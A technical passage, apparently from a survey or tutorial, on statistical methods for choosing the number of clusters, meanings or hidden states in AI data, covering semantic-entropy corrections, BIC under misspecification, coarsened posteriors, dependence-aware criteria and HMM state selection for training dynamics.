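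A classifier trained to recognise entailment makes these judgements. The program takes the answers one at a time, adds each to an existing group if the entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new group. The analyst never sets K, but choosing the classifier and how strictly to apply the rule has much the same effect.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a human annotator on 131 questions with several correct answers, using 100 GPT-4o-mini answers per question. The classifier and the annotator agreed on 85% of answer pairs where the annotator saw several meanings, and on 89% where the annotator saw only one. In the second case, every disagreement is a false split, which adds a meaning that does not exist.

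Even perfect clustering would miss rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues point out that if the probability of each meaning is proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank from most to least common, ten answers should miss at least one meaning on average when there are five or more meanings.

### Estimating how many are missing

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a few captured animals, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. The Good–Turing method estimates a sample's coverage, the total probability of all the categories that have already appeared:

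C = 1 − f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of singletons, the categories that appear only once. If we set aside one of the n answers, its meaning is missing from the rest exactly when its category is a singleton. This is true of f₁ of the n answers, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning.

Dividing the number of observed meanings, k, by the coverage gives an estimate of the total number, kn/(n − f₁). This estimate tends to be too low because it is based on the assumption that unseen meanings are on average as probable as the seen ones, when they are usually rarer.

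For example, ten answers might fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1:

1. There are five observed meanings and three singletons, so the coverage is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.
2. The estimated total is 5/0.7 ≈ 7.1 meanings, which suggests that about two have yet to appear.
3. The chance that an eleventh answer brings a new meaning is about 30%.

The estimate is sensitive to individual classifier decisions. If the classifier had matched two of the lone answers with each other, the group sizes would be 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the estimated total would drop to 4.4.

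The formula also returns just the observed count when there are no singletons, and divides by zero when all ten answers differ. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses the classifier's entailment probabilities without first sorting answers into groups. This method links the answers in a network, weights each link by the average entailment probability in the two directions, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian matrix. The estimate is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ). If entailment is complete within each of k groups and absent between them, the sum is exactly k. Partial entailment gives values between whole numbers. The hybrid estimator takes the larger of the spectral and Good–Turing estimates, or the spectral estimate alone when every answer is a singleton. In the example, a spectral estimate of 4.6 would leave the hybrid at 7.1.

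Researchers often want the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, which is zero if all answers mean the same and rises as they spread over more meanings. In the example, the observed frequencies give an entropy of 1.36 nats. The adjusted version multiplies each frequency by 0.7, the ratio of observed to estimated meanings, and divides each term by the probability that a meaning with that adjusted frequency would appear in ten answers. This gives 1.81 nats, which exceeds the maximum of 1.61 nats for five meanings because the adjustment allows for meanings that have not appeared.

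### Tests with ten answers

McCabe and colleagues tested the adjustment on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Nobody knows the true entropy of a model's answers, so they used an estimate from 100 answers as the target and measured how close each method came with only ten. The hybrid had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. These are the errors for Mistral-7B:

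| Question set | Observed frequencies | Good–Turing coverage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Questions with many correct answers | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The target can also miss rare meanings, though McCabe and colleagues found that, well before the hundredth answer, each further batch of ten added little information. The adjustment can also overshoot. On three questions, Gemma-3's first ten answers happened to include a very rare second meaning, and the hybrid entropy was about ten times too high.

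The researchers also tested how well eleven measures of uncertainty flag wrong answers. The hybrid count of meanings plausibly ranked between first and fourth, and the spectral estimate between first and third. The plain count and the Good–Turing count both fell between seventh and eleventh. Correcting for unseen meanings by itself therefore had no detectable benefit on this task, and the hybrid's advantage probably comes from the graded entailment probabilities.

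McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, replace the singleton formula with a condition that the estimate must satisfy:

1. Assume that the unseen meanings have a total probability m, divided equally among ν of them, and multiply the observed frequencies by 1 − m.
2. Compute how much probability a new sample of the same size from this distribution would miss on average.
3. Adjust m until it equals the result of step 2.

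For the ten answers above, this gives m ≈ 0.20 if there are two unseen meanings and m ≈ 0.30 if there are five. The method therefore first needs an estimate of the number of unseen meanings. McCabe and Huang get it from a separate estimator, and report that their main results do not depend much on which one they use.

SENECA was tested on simulated samples of ten observations from 72 distributions with 2 to 50 categories. When there were more categories than observations, it estimated entropy with the lowest average error for all eight families of distribution. For equally likely categories, its error was 0.49 nats, compared with 1.39 for the observed frequencies and 0.73 for the Good–Turing adjustment. With ten categories or fewer, its advantage over the observed frequencies was much smaller, with errors of 0.25 and 0.33 nats respectively. No method can reliably estimate the number of categories,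 S, from fewer than about S/ln S observations, and by that standard ten observations are enough for at most 35 categories.

SENECA also ranked first overall in estimating the species diversity of 58 insect collections, but it had almost no advantage on language models. Across five models and six question sets, SENECA and four other corrected entropies detected wrong answers slightly better than the uncorrected one, but the average scores of the five corrected entropies differed by less than 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spectral estimate again came first. Someone who only wants to catch wrong answers therefore has little reason to refine the entropy further. Anyone who reports that a model gave five distinct answers, however, should also report how many of them occurred once.

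### How BIC's threshold falls

With thousands of observations, unseen categories matter less and the assumed shape of a cluster matters more. Take a latent class model with ten yes/no items, where each extra class costs 11 parameters. BIC accepts the class if it raises the log-likelihood by more than (11/2) ln n nats. This threshold rises with n, but so slowly that the gain needed from each observation collapses:

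| Observations | Total gain needed (nats) | Gain needed per observation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34 | 0.068 |
| 5,000 | 47 | 0.0094 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 0.0012 |
| 500,000 | 72 | 0.00014 |

If the model is correct, BIC keeps rejecting surplus classes as n grows, because the total improvement in fit from adding them stays bounded. If the model is slightly wrong, an extra class can improve the fit by a small average amount per observation, so the total improvement grows in proportion to n. With an improvement of 0.001 nats per observation, BIC adds a class at about 60,600 observations. AIC, whose threshold is always 11 nats, adds it at 11,000.

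Suppose a single class describes ten behaviours in a set of transcripts perfectly, except that two of the behaviours, each present in half the transcripts, have a correlation of 0.045, perhaps because they share some wording in the checklist. Ignoring this correlation lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.045²/2 ≈ 0.001 nats per transcript, and a second class can capture the correlation completely. In 500 transcripts, the standard error of a correlation is also about 0.045, so an analyst would probably not notice the misfit. With 61,000 independent transcripts, BIC would select two classes.

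In the earlier invented example of 1,000 transcripts, a fourth class gained 15 nats, which was too little for BIC to select it. By the same calculation, BIC would select the fourth class at about 2,900 transcripts if the gain stayed at 0.015 nats per transcript. ICL is less likely to add classes as n grows, since its penalty for uncertain assignments also grows in proportion to n.

A steady gain can come from a real but rare type of failure as well as from misfit. If a failure occurs in one transcript in 5,000, and giving it its own class improves the fit to each such transcript by a net 5 nats, the average gain over all transcripts is also 0.001 nats. The likelihood can't distinguish this case from the correlated checklist items, so the analyst has to read the transcripts in the new class.

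### The Cai–Campbell–Broderick theorem

Earlier results showed that a mixture with a prior on K will find the true K if the component family is correct. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that this fails under even the slightest misspecification. If the observations are independent draws from a distribution that is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, the posterior probability of each finite K tends to zero as the sample grows, so the posterior keeps shifting to larger K instead of settling on one value.

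The theorem has four conditions:

- Mixtures of the assumed components can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired, and the prior gives positive probability to the mixtures within any Kullback–Leibler distance of it.
- Similar parameter values give similar components.
- No two different sets of components and weights give the same finite mixture.
- If a component's parameters run off to an extreme, the component becomes either arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily peaked.

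Gaussian components with unrestricted means and covariances satisfy the last three. The first is also mild, because enough Gaussians can approximate most smooth distributions.

The proof has two steps. First, a standard theorem shows that the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. Second, mixtures with at most k components can't come arbitrarily close to it. If they could, some sequence of them would converge to it. If the parameters in that sequence stayed within a bounded region, the limit would itself be a mixture of at most k components, contradicting the assumption that the true distribution is not such a mixture. Otherwise, some component with appreciable weight would become flat or peaked, and the sequence couldn't converge to the true distribution. Some neighbourhood of the true distribution therefore contains no mixture with k components or fewer.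 The posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability inside that neighbourhood, and so on mixtures with more than k components.

Setting a maximum for K does not help much, because the posterior then typically concentrates on that maximum. If the analyst chose the maximum for convenience, the data have not informed the estimate of K.

The theorem applies more readily to embeddings and activations than to checklists. Ten yes/no items have only 1,024 possible patterns, and 512 classes can reproduce any distribution over them exactly, with one class for each pattern of the first nine items and a separate probability in each class of a yes on the tenth. The true distribution is therefore always a finite mixture, so K must eventually stop growing, though possibly at a number far too large to be useful.

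Cai and colleagues also showed the effect in finite samples by fitting Gaussian mixtures to nested datasets of 50 to 10,000 simulated observations. When the data came from one or two Gaussians, the posterior settled on the right number. When the data came from Laplace distributions, it kept moving to higher numbers as the datasets grew. Replacing 1% of the data from a two-Gaussian mixture with Laplace noise caused the same drift.

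They then used two gene-expression datasets in which biologists had labelled the groups. One covered 3,008 mouse brain cells with 558 measurements each, and the other covered 203 samples of human lung tissue with 1,543 measurements each. They drew random subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. With 100 mouse cells, the posterior matched the labelled number of cell types, but it moved to higher and higher numbers as they added cells. The same happened with the lung data, where the posterior matched the labelled number only in the smallest subsets.

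Some of the extra components might be real subtypes that the labels do not separate, but that can't explain why the number of components also grew in the simulated Laplace data. The model also made the crude assumption that genes vary independently within each cell type, so its misfit was probably much larger than the slight one in the theorem. The agreement at 100 cells is not evidence in favour of small samples. K was rising with sample size and happened to be correct at that point, which nobody could have known without the labels.

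Researchers who cluster AI data can easily repeat the nested-subset test. If K is still rising at the full sample size, the reported number depends on the size of the dataset as well as its contents. A flat curve is better evidence that the number reflects the contents, though K could still rise in a larger sample.

### Flexible shapes and merged components

The most direct remedy is to let components take more shapes. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) simulated samples of only 200 observations from two groups. When the errors were Gaussian, every method chose two components with high probability. With other error distributions, the Gaussian model tended to choose too many, especially when the data contained outliers. Models with heavier-tailed errors, or with an error distribution estimated from the data, usually still chose two.

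Flexible components postpone the problem, because real data rarely match the larger family exactly either. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) groups blood cells using components that can be lopsided, and still adds a separate protection against misfit because the samples are so large. A single component that could take any shape would fit the whole dataset, so the analyst has to decide which shapes count as one cluster, for example by allowing only those with a single peak.

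Another approach keeps simple components and merges them after fitting, so that several Gaussians can describe one cluster. More data may then add components without adding clusters. The analyst has to choose how much two components must overlap before they count as one, and reasonable rules disagree. One rule merges components that together form a single hump, which two equally weighted Gaussians with the same spread do if their means are at most two standard deviations apart. Another rule merges any pair for which the best assignment of points to components is wrong more than 5% of the time, and it would merge the same two Gaussians at distances of up to 3.3 standard deviations. At a distance of three, the first rule gives two clusters and the second gives one. Cai and colleagues note that the large-sample behaviour of the posterior on K is unknown for models whose components are themselves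 mixtures, so there is no guarantee that merging will make the number of clusters settle as the sample grows.

Using the right number of clusters also doesn't guarantee finding the right groups. *Bayesian Learning of Clinically Meaningful Sepsis Phenotypes in Northern Tanzania* (2024) simulated three clusters with non-Gaussian shapes and set k-means and hierarchical clustering to find three. Both methods failed completely to recover the clusters.

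### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, leave the components alone and change what the model has to explain. An ordinary posterior assumes that the model generated exactly the observed data. A coarsened posterior assumes only that it generated data close to them. If the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the tolerance has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the calculation reduces approximately to raising the likelihood to the power

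ζ = 1/(1 + n/α)

When n is much smaller than α, the power ζ is close to 1 and has little effect. When n is large, the model behaves as though it had nζ observations, which never exceeds α. For example, with α = 100 and n = 10,000, ζ is about 0.0099 and nζ is about 99.

Miller and Dunson fitted mixtures of Gaussians to samples of 20 to 10,000 points from two lopsided groups. The ordinary posterior used more Gaussians as the sample grew, while the coarsened posterior with α = 100 favoured two at every large sample size. In a dataset of 4,215 galaxy velocities, values of α between 100 and 500 gave three or four large groups, similar to those visible in a histogram. The ordinary posterior split them into many small ones.

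For the latent class model with ten items, if we combine the reduced likelihood with a BIC-style penalty and set α = 500, an extra class must improve the log-likelihood by about 0.068 nats per observation, however many observations there are. This is the ordinary threshold at n = 500, so choosing α caps the effective sample size. The cap makes real but rare classes harder to detect. For example, a failure type that makes up 1% of the transcripts counts as at most five observations, even if the dataset contains 10,000 examples of it.

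Miller and Dunson had no way to estimate α from the data. They suggest choosing it from the expected size of the misfit, or comparing results over a range of values. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) adds that tolerating a certain misfit in the whole distribution does not guarantee a meaningful number of components. A small component can have quite the wrong shape and still contribute little to the total misfit.

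In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) allow each component to depart from its assumed shape by up to a tolerance ρ. Their method fits a model for each candidate number of components K and estimates how far the observations assigned to each component depart from that shape. It adds up the amounts by which these departures exceed ρ and picks the smallest K with the lowest total. They prove that this finds the true K in large samples if ρ equals the largest departure among the true components and every model with fewer components fits badly enough. The second condition excludes cases where two real groups together look like one group whose departure is within ρ.

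Li and colleagues set ρ with labelled data where they could. A value of 1.16 gave the most accurate clusters on all six of the blood-cell datasets they used, which experts had sorted by hand. On six further datasets, the method had an average accuracy score of 0.91, the same as coarsening, and took 2 hours where coarsening took 30. The older elbow method, which picks the point where extra clusters stop reducing the spread within clusters by much, scored 0.95. The new method compared better in their simulations with two or three dimensions, where it chose the wrong K 18% of the time and the elbow, silhouette and gap methods each did so at least 40% of the time.

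When there are no labelled examples, Li and colleagues recommend plotting the total against ρ and choosing the first K that stays best over a substantial range of ρ. The analyst still has to judge what range is substantial. For clusters of language-model behaviour, a few hundred transcripts sorted by hand could provide the calibration, as long as the new transcripts depart from the assumed shape in a similar way.

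### Four classes from a million personas

*Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* uses an unusually large sample, all 1,000,000 AI-written descriptions of fictional people in a Korean-language dataset from NVIDIA. A program with a fixed dictionary recorded whether each description mentioned viewing, sharing, gaming, reading or listening to digital content. Viewing appeared in 41.5% of the descriptions, and each of the other activities appeared in 3.7% to 7.0%. Only 9.0% mentioned two or more activities.

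| Classes | Log-likelihood | Gain from last class | AIC | BIC | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,476,402 | | 2,952,813 | 2,952,873 | |
| 2 | −1,468,660 | 7,742 | 2,937,342 | 2,937,471 | 41.5% |
| 3 | −1,464,392 | 4,268 | 2,928,818 | 2,929,019 | 22.3% |
| 4 | −1,463,994 | 398 | 2,928,034 | **2,928,306** | 2.1% |
| 5 | −1,463,979 | 15 | **2,928,015** | 2,928,358 | 0.8% |

Each extra class adds six parameters, so with a million records it must raise the log-likelihood by 41 nats to improve BIC and by 6 nats to improve AIC. BIC selects four classes and AIC selects five. If the gains per record stayed the same, BIC would select three classes with fewer than about 86,000 records and five with more than roughly three million.

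The researchers, Eunjeong Song and Sehee Hong, anticipated this and decided before the analysis that neither the sample size nor a p-value could justify another class on its own. A new class had to show a new combination of activities, not just divide an existing class by how much its members mentioned or isolate a handful of records.

The fifth class failed this test, since it mostly split the class with few mentions according to how often viewing appeared. The five-class solution was also unstable, because the fitting program reached its best log-likelihood from only one of its random starts. The four-class solution contained a small class in which every description mentioned listening and few mentioned anything else. This class held 2.1% of the descriptions, which is below the usual 5% warning level but still amounts to about 21,000 descriptions. Four classes also reproduced the data almost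 exactly, with predicted counts for the 32 possible patterns that differed from the observed counts by a total of 675 records, compared with 8,602 for three classes and 394 for five.

A likelihood-ratio test gave p < 0.001 at every step, including the step from four classes to five. The test's null hypothesis is that the smaller model is exactly right, and with a million records the test can detect an improvement of 0.000015 nats per record. No simple model of AI-written text is likely to be exactly right, so the test would probably have rejected any number of classes that the five items could support. Even the five-class model, which has almost as many parameters as the data can determine, fitted the patterns significantly worse than a perfect model would. The p-values therefore give no reason to stop at one number rather than another.

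The coding dictionary affected the chosen number of classes at least as much as the sample size did. When Song and Hong kept only unambiguous brand names, mentions of listening fell to 0.03% of the descriptions, the listening class disappeared and BIC selected three classes. When they added more general expressions, BIC kept improving up to five classes, the most they tried, though the four-class solution still had the same types. They used the same million descriptions each time, so these changes in K came entirely from which words they counted.

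## What dependence between observations does to the choice

Data about AI models usually come in groups or sequences whose members resemble one another:

- Tokens in one document share a topic and a style.
- Sentences in one reasoning trace work on the same problem.
- Repeated answers to one prompt respond to the same wording.
- Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, because training changes the weights only slightly between them.
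- Networks trained from different seeds on the same data learn from the same examples.

The log-likelihood of an ordinary mixture model sums one term per observation, which is correct only if the observations are independent. When observations share information, the sum counts the shared part several times, and rules that use this sum tend to select too many clusters.

### Copying the data

In a hypothetical example, an analyst has scored 500 independent transcripts on ten yes/no behaviours. Another latent class would add 11 parameters and raise the log-likelihood by 20 nats. BIC rejects the class because it requires a gain of 34 nats.

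Suppose that a faulty script saves every transcript ten times. The best-fitting parameters stay the same, but each term of the log-likelihood appears ten times, so the gain rises from 20 to 200 nats. BIC's threshold of (11/2) ln n rises only from 34 to 47 nats. The model with the extra class now has the better BIC, although the copies add no information.

AIC is affected even more, because its threshold stays at 11 nats. Cross-validation with random folds fails too. With ten folds, the probability that all nine copies of a held-out transcript land in its own fold, leaving none in the training data, is one in a billion. The held-out score is then practically the training score, which nearly always improves as K rises.

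### Partly dependent observations

Real dependence is weaker than copying. Suppose the data consist of groups of m observations, and any two observations in a group have correlation r. The variance of the overall average is then larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

D = 1 + (m − 1)r

Survey statisticians call D the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by D gives the effective sample size. In the copying example, r = 1 and m = 10, so D = 10 and the 5,000 records have an effective sample size of 500.

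For 1,000 reasoning traces of 50 sentences each with r = 0.3, D is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 50,000 sentences are equivalent to about 3,200 independent ones. Longer traces would hardly help, because a trace can never count for more than 1/r, or about 3.3, independent sentences. Doubling the number of traces would double the effective sample size.

In a sequence, the correlation between two observations often shrinks by a constant factor ρ with each step between them. The effective sample size is then about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For 1,000 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, it is about 53.

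To estimate D, an analyst can average a measurement within each trace, divide the variance of these averages by the overall variance, and multiply by m. In the example, the variance of the trace averages would be 31% of the overall variance, compared with 2% if the sentences were independent. D differs from one measurement to another, so a single value for a whole model is only an approximation.

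These numbers are large enough to stop BIC from reliably rejecting unnecessary parameters. With independent data, an unnecessary regular parameter raises the log-likelihood by half a nat on average, and BIC's penalty for it at n = 50,000 is 5.4 nats. With D = 15.7, the average gain is D/2, or 7.9 nats, and the probability that BIC keeps the parameter rises from 0.1% to 41%. The penalty grows with n while D stays fixed, but it exceeds the average gain only beyond about 6.6 million sentences. These figures are only a guide, because surplus components are not regular parameters.

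An analyst who puts the effective sample size into BIC's penalty also has to divide the log-likelihood by D. Changing the penalty alone makes matters worse, because it lowers the threshold for adding a class while the log-likelihood remains overstated about sixteenfold. For 11 parameters, the threshold falls from 60 nats at n = 50,000 to 44 nats at n = 3,200, so a class with an apparent gain of 50 nats would fail the original threshold but pass the lower one. Dividing that gain by D leaves about 3 nats, which is far below either threshold, so BIC rejects the class.

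### Raising the penalty

Composite-likelihood criteria make the correction in the penalty instead. A composite likelihood multiplies together terms that are each valid alone, here one per observation, as though they were independent. It still gives sensible parameter estimates if the dependence is not too strong, but it overstates their precision. *Model comparison with composite likelihood information criteria* (2014) gives the two main criteria:

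CL-AIC = −2ℓ + 2p\* and CL-BIC = −2ℓ + p\* ln n, where p\* = tr(J⁻¹I)

As in Takeuchi's criterion, J is the curvature of the log-likelihood and I is the variance of its slope, but this variance now includes the covariance between observations in the same group. For reasoning traces, the analyst adds up the slopes of all the sentences in each trace and measures how much these sums vary between traces.

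If the observations are independent and the model is correct, p\* equals the ordinary parameter count p. If every slope has the same design effect D, then p\* = Dp, and CL-BIC makes the same choice as BIC with the log-likelihood divided by D. In the copying example, the 11 parameters count as 110. With n = 500, the threshold is 342 nats, so CL-BIC rejects the class because adding it raised the log-likelihood by only 200 nats.

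*Composite likelihood inference for the Poisson log-normal model* (2024) credits CL-AIC to Varin and Vidoni (2005) and CL-BIC to Gao and Song (2010), who proved that CL-BIC is consistent. Their proof assumes many independent groups, which a collection of traces can provide but a single long sequence can't.

The best test of CL-BIC comes from social networks. In *How Many Communities Are There?*, Saldana, Yu and Feng (2014) divided the nodes of a network into communities, using a model in which the chance of a link depends only on the communities of the two nodes it joins. In real networks, links that share a node are usually dependent even when the communities are known. The researchers simulated networks of 420 nodes in four communities and made links from the same node slightly correlated. They allowed K from 1 to 18 and drew 200 networks for each setting.

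| Largest correlation between links | BIC correct | CL-BIC correct | Median excess when BIC was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 40% | 100% | 2 communities |
| 0.09 | 14% | 92% | 3 communities |
| 0.12 | 3% | 81% | 5 communities |

Such weak correlations did so much damage because the correlated groups were large. A correlation of 0.06 among 419 links gives a design effect of 26. A correlation of only 0.06 between the tokens of a document is therefore not small enough to ignore.

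The correction did not reduce accuracy in a design without correlation, where CL-BIC found four communities in every network. It did less well when nodes also differed in how many links they had. In the hardest of those settings, CL-BIC was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for BIC. Saldana and colleagues expect CL-BIC to be consistent for a single growing network if the correlation is not severe, but they have not proved it.

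When a mixture model has a surplus component, J has no inverse, so p\* becomes unstable in the comparison that decides K. Saldana and colleagues avoided this by first assigning each node to one community with a separate algorithm, which makes J diagonal. Most analyses of transcripts or embeddings would have to give up uncertain memberships to do the same, so cross-validation is often more practical.

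### Grouped and blocked folds

Grouped folds put all the observations from one source in the same part, either training or test. In the copying example, this multiplies every held-out score by ten and leaves the best K unchanged. Standard errors also have to be computed across groups, since 50,000 sentences from 1,000 traces provide only 1,000 independent scores.

The right way to group the folds depends on where the analyst wants to use the clusters. With 100 prompts and 20 traces per prompt, grouping by trace tests whether the clusters describe new traces for the same prompts, while grouping by prompt tests whether they describe new prompts, which is usually the more ambitious claim.

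Grouping matters most in high dimensions. Consider again 1,000 traces of 50 sentences with r = 0.3, now measured in many independent directions of an embedding. Suppose there are no types of sentence at all. Each trace has its own average, drawn from a single Gaussian, and its sentences scatter around that average. Compare one Gaussian for all the sentences with a mixture that has one component per trace:

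1. Knowing the trace improves the fit by ½ ln(1/0.7), or 0.18 nats, per sentence in each direction.
2. Spreading the weight over 1,000 components costs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per sentence.
3. Beyond about 90 directions, the improvement exceeds this cost and BIC's penalty for all the extra means.

BIC then selects 1,000 clusters over one. Cross-validation with random folds leads to the same mistake, because nearly every held-out sentence has neighbours from its own trace in the training set. With grouped folds, the single Gaussian scores better, because the averages of new traces differ from those of the training traces and the single Gaussian is the correct distribution for a sentence from a new trace.

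The analyst can do a quick check without refitting by counting how many traces contribute to each cluster. If most of a cluster's sentences come from one or two traces, the cluster probably describes those traces rather than a type of sentence.

A single long sequence has no separate groups, so analysts use blocked folds. They cut the sequence into long contiguous blocks, hold out one at a time, and leave a gap on each side. With ρ = 0.9, a gap of 20 steps reduces the correlation between its two ends to 0.12. Longer blocks leak less information, but holding one out is more likely to remove all of a rare state from the training data. The test segment of Claude's reasoning session had a related problem, since it probably contained only one of the two benchmarks.

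### Choosing the number of hidden states

The remaining option is to include the dependence in the model. A two-level mixture gives each trace its own proportions of sentence classes, while a hidden Markov model (HMM) links successive states. But a standard HMM assumes that successive observations are independent once the states are known. If they aren't, extra states can capture the dependence that the model leaves out.

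Suppose a quantity drifts smoothly, with a correlation of 0.9 between steps and no regimes. Knowing the last value improves the prediction of the next by 0.83 nats on average, or 830 nats over 1,000 steps. An autoregressive model, in which each value depends directly on the last, captures all of this with one extra parameter. A standard HMM can only approximate the drift as a series of fixed levels, with one state for each. Going from one state to five adds only 110 nats to the BIC penalty, so BIC can easily favour spurious states.

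Ecologists ran into this problem when fitting HMMs to animal movements. The criteria, especially AIC, selected far more states than they expected. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle et al., 2017) used simulations to show that extra states absorb structure the model leaves out. The simulated data came from two very different states, each with a 0.9 probability of continuing at the next step. Under seven kinds of misspecification, AIC and BIC tended to choose too many states, and ICL did best.

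Nasri, Rémillard and Thioub (2023) report the opposite result in *Are Information Criteria Good Enough to Choose the Right the Number of Regimes*. They simulated sequences of 250 steps in which each value depended on earlier values as well as on the regime, and they fitted models that included this dependence. The table shows how often each method chose the right number of regimes in one of their two experiments, with 100 sequences per row and up to four regimes allowed.

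| Data | True regimes | AIC | BIC | ICL | Fit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Gaussian | 2 | 36% | 95% | 87% | 98% |
| Poisson counts | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Poisson counts | 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

BIC did very well on the Gaussian data. On the count data it chose one regime every time, so its perfect score in the third row doesn't show that it can identify the right number of regimes. The two count regimes were too similar to separate in 250 steps. When the researchers moved the regimes' averages far enough apart, AIC, BIC and the fit test all did very well.

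The two studies are compatible. BIC tends to choose too many states when the model omits some dependence, and too few when the model is right but the states are hard to tell apart. A single dataset may have both problems, and the errors needn't cancel.

The fit test in the last column is the researchers' own proposal:

1. Fit one regime, and compute for each step the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one observed.
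2. Compare these probabilities with a uniform distribution, which they should follow if the model is correct.
3. Simulate data from the fitted model to find how large a difference arises by chance.
4. Add regimes one at a time until the test no longer rejects the model at the 5% level.

Unlike a criterion, this test can show that no candidate fits. However, it checks only whether the probabilities are uniform overall, so it could miss dependence that remains between steps. With enough data it will also reject any imperfect model, which again favours a larger K. Nasri and colleagues found that none of the three was clearly best and recommend reporting AIC, BIC and the fit test together.

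*Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) proposes a method for the misspecified case. The method maximises the likelihood with two penalties, one on the long-run share of time in each state and one on the states' parameters, and estimates the number of states in the same step. In simulations with misspecified models, it found the right number more often than AIC and BIC. The paper also applies the method to narwhal movements, where the true number is unknown.

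### Counting the stages of training

Hu and colleagues brought these methods to neural network training in 2023. Alongside their main HMM, which used 14 summary statistics of the weights, they fitted k-means to the same statistics and a second HMM to just one of them, the overall size of the weights (the L2 norm). BIC chose very different numbers from the same training runs:

| Task | k-means | HMM, one statistic | HMM, 14 statistics |
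|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Sparse parities (a logic task) | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 11 | 6 |

K-means reached the researchers' limit of sixteen clusters and would probably have used more if allowed. It ignores the order of the checkpoints and counts each one as new evidence, although each nearly repeats the last. It also forms round clusters, so it needs many of them to cover a long, curved path.

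The gap between the two HMMs depends more on how many parameters each state has and how flexible they make it. If its covariance matrix is unrestricted, a state that describes 14 statistics has 119 output parameters, compared with two for a state that describes one. Each state with more parameters can cover a longer stretch of training. Hu and colleagues warn that BIC values are not comparable between these types of model, so we can't use BIC to decide whether modular addition has 16, 15 or 6 stages.

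The researchers held out whole runs, a fifth of the total, for validation, so no run was split between the training and validation sets. But their HMM has no direct link between successive checkpoints, so smooth drift within a stage can still produce extra states. They suggest an autoregressive HMM as future work.

The paths that runs take through the states are more informative than the number of states. For CIFAR-100, BIC selected five states both for ordinary training and for training without batch normalisation and residual connections, which stabilise training. In ordinary training, all 40 runs followed the same path. Without the two features, 12 runs entered a slow state and took an average of 7,260 steps to reach the accuracy threshold, compared with 3,530 for runs that took the direct path.

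The researchers also predicted when each run would reach its threshold from the share of time it spent in each state. These shares explained 98% of the variance for modular addition and 9% for ordinary CIFAR-100, where the runs hardly differed. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because a run that learns late necessarily spends longer in the early states, so almost any division with a boundary near the moment of learning would predict the timing well.

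### Eleven states from 35 windows

In *Latent States in Neural Networks* (July 2026), Kevin Guan extends the approach from checkpoints of one network to separate networks trained on data from successive periods. He tests whether the weights can be used to detect when the data changed. One dataset, Fakeddit, contains Reddit posts in six categories of true and misleading content, divided into 35 windows of 60 days. The other contains Yelp reviews with one to five stars, divided into 56 windows of 90 days.

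For each window, Guan trained ten small classifiers from different seeds. The analysis then had four steps:

1. Reorder the hidden units so that the weights of different networks are comparable.
2. Reduce each network's weights to three principal components, which keep about 11% of the variance.
3. Average the ten seeds, leaving one point per window.
4. Fit an HMM that can stay in its state or advance to the next, but never return to an earlier one.

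BIC chose 11 states for Fakeddit and 16 for Yelp, which are large numbers for so little data. Each state has three means and three variances, and each except the last has a free probability of staying, so K states need 7K − 1 parameters. The Fakeddit model has 76 parameters for 105 numbers (35 windows with three values each), and the Yelp model has 111 for 168. The average Fakeddit state covers about three windows, which is very few for estimating a variance.

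The most probable sequence for Yelp never enters the last of its 16 states. That is odd, because an unused state adds to BIC's penalty without improving the fit. EM may have stopped at a local maximum, or the data used to choose K may have differed from the averages used to fit the final model.

The published scores point to the second explanation. The lowest BIC for Fakeddit was about −426. To reach that score with the 35 averages, a point's distance from the centre of its state would typically have to be within about 1% of the overall spread. With all 350 individual networks, it would have to be within about 13%, which is far more plausible. If all 350 were used, BIC counted the ten seeds in each window as separate evidence, much like the ten copies of each transcript. An extra state would then have to raise the log-likelihood by 20.5 nats, compared with 12.4 for a single sequence of 35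 windows, but that is only about 2 nats per seed.

Guan also checked K by cross-validation, leaving out one seed at a time. The held-out score levelled off at 10 or 11 states for Fakeddit and was still rising slightly at 16 for Yelp. But the held-out networks had learned from the same windows of data as the others, so no window was new to the model. The check therefore shows that the states reappear with a new seed, but it can't show that 11 states describe the timeline better than five.

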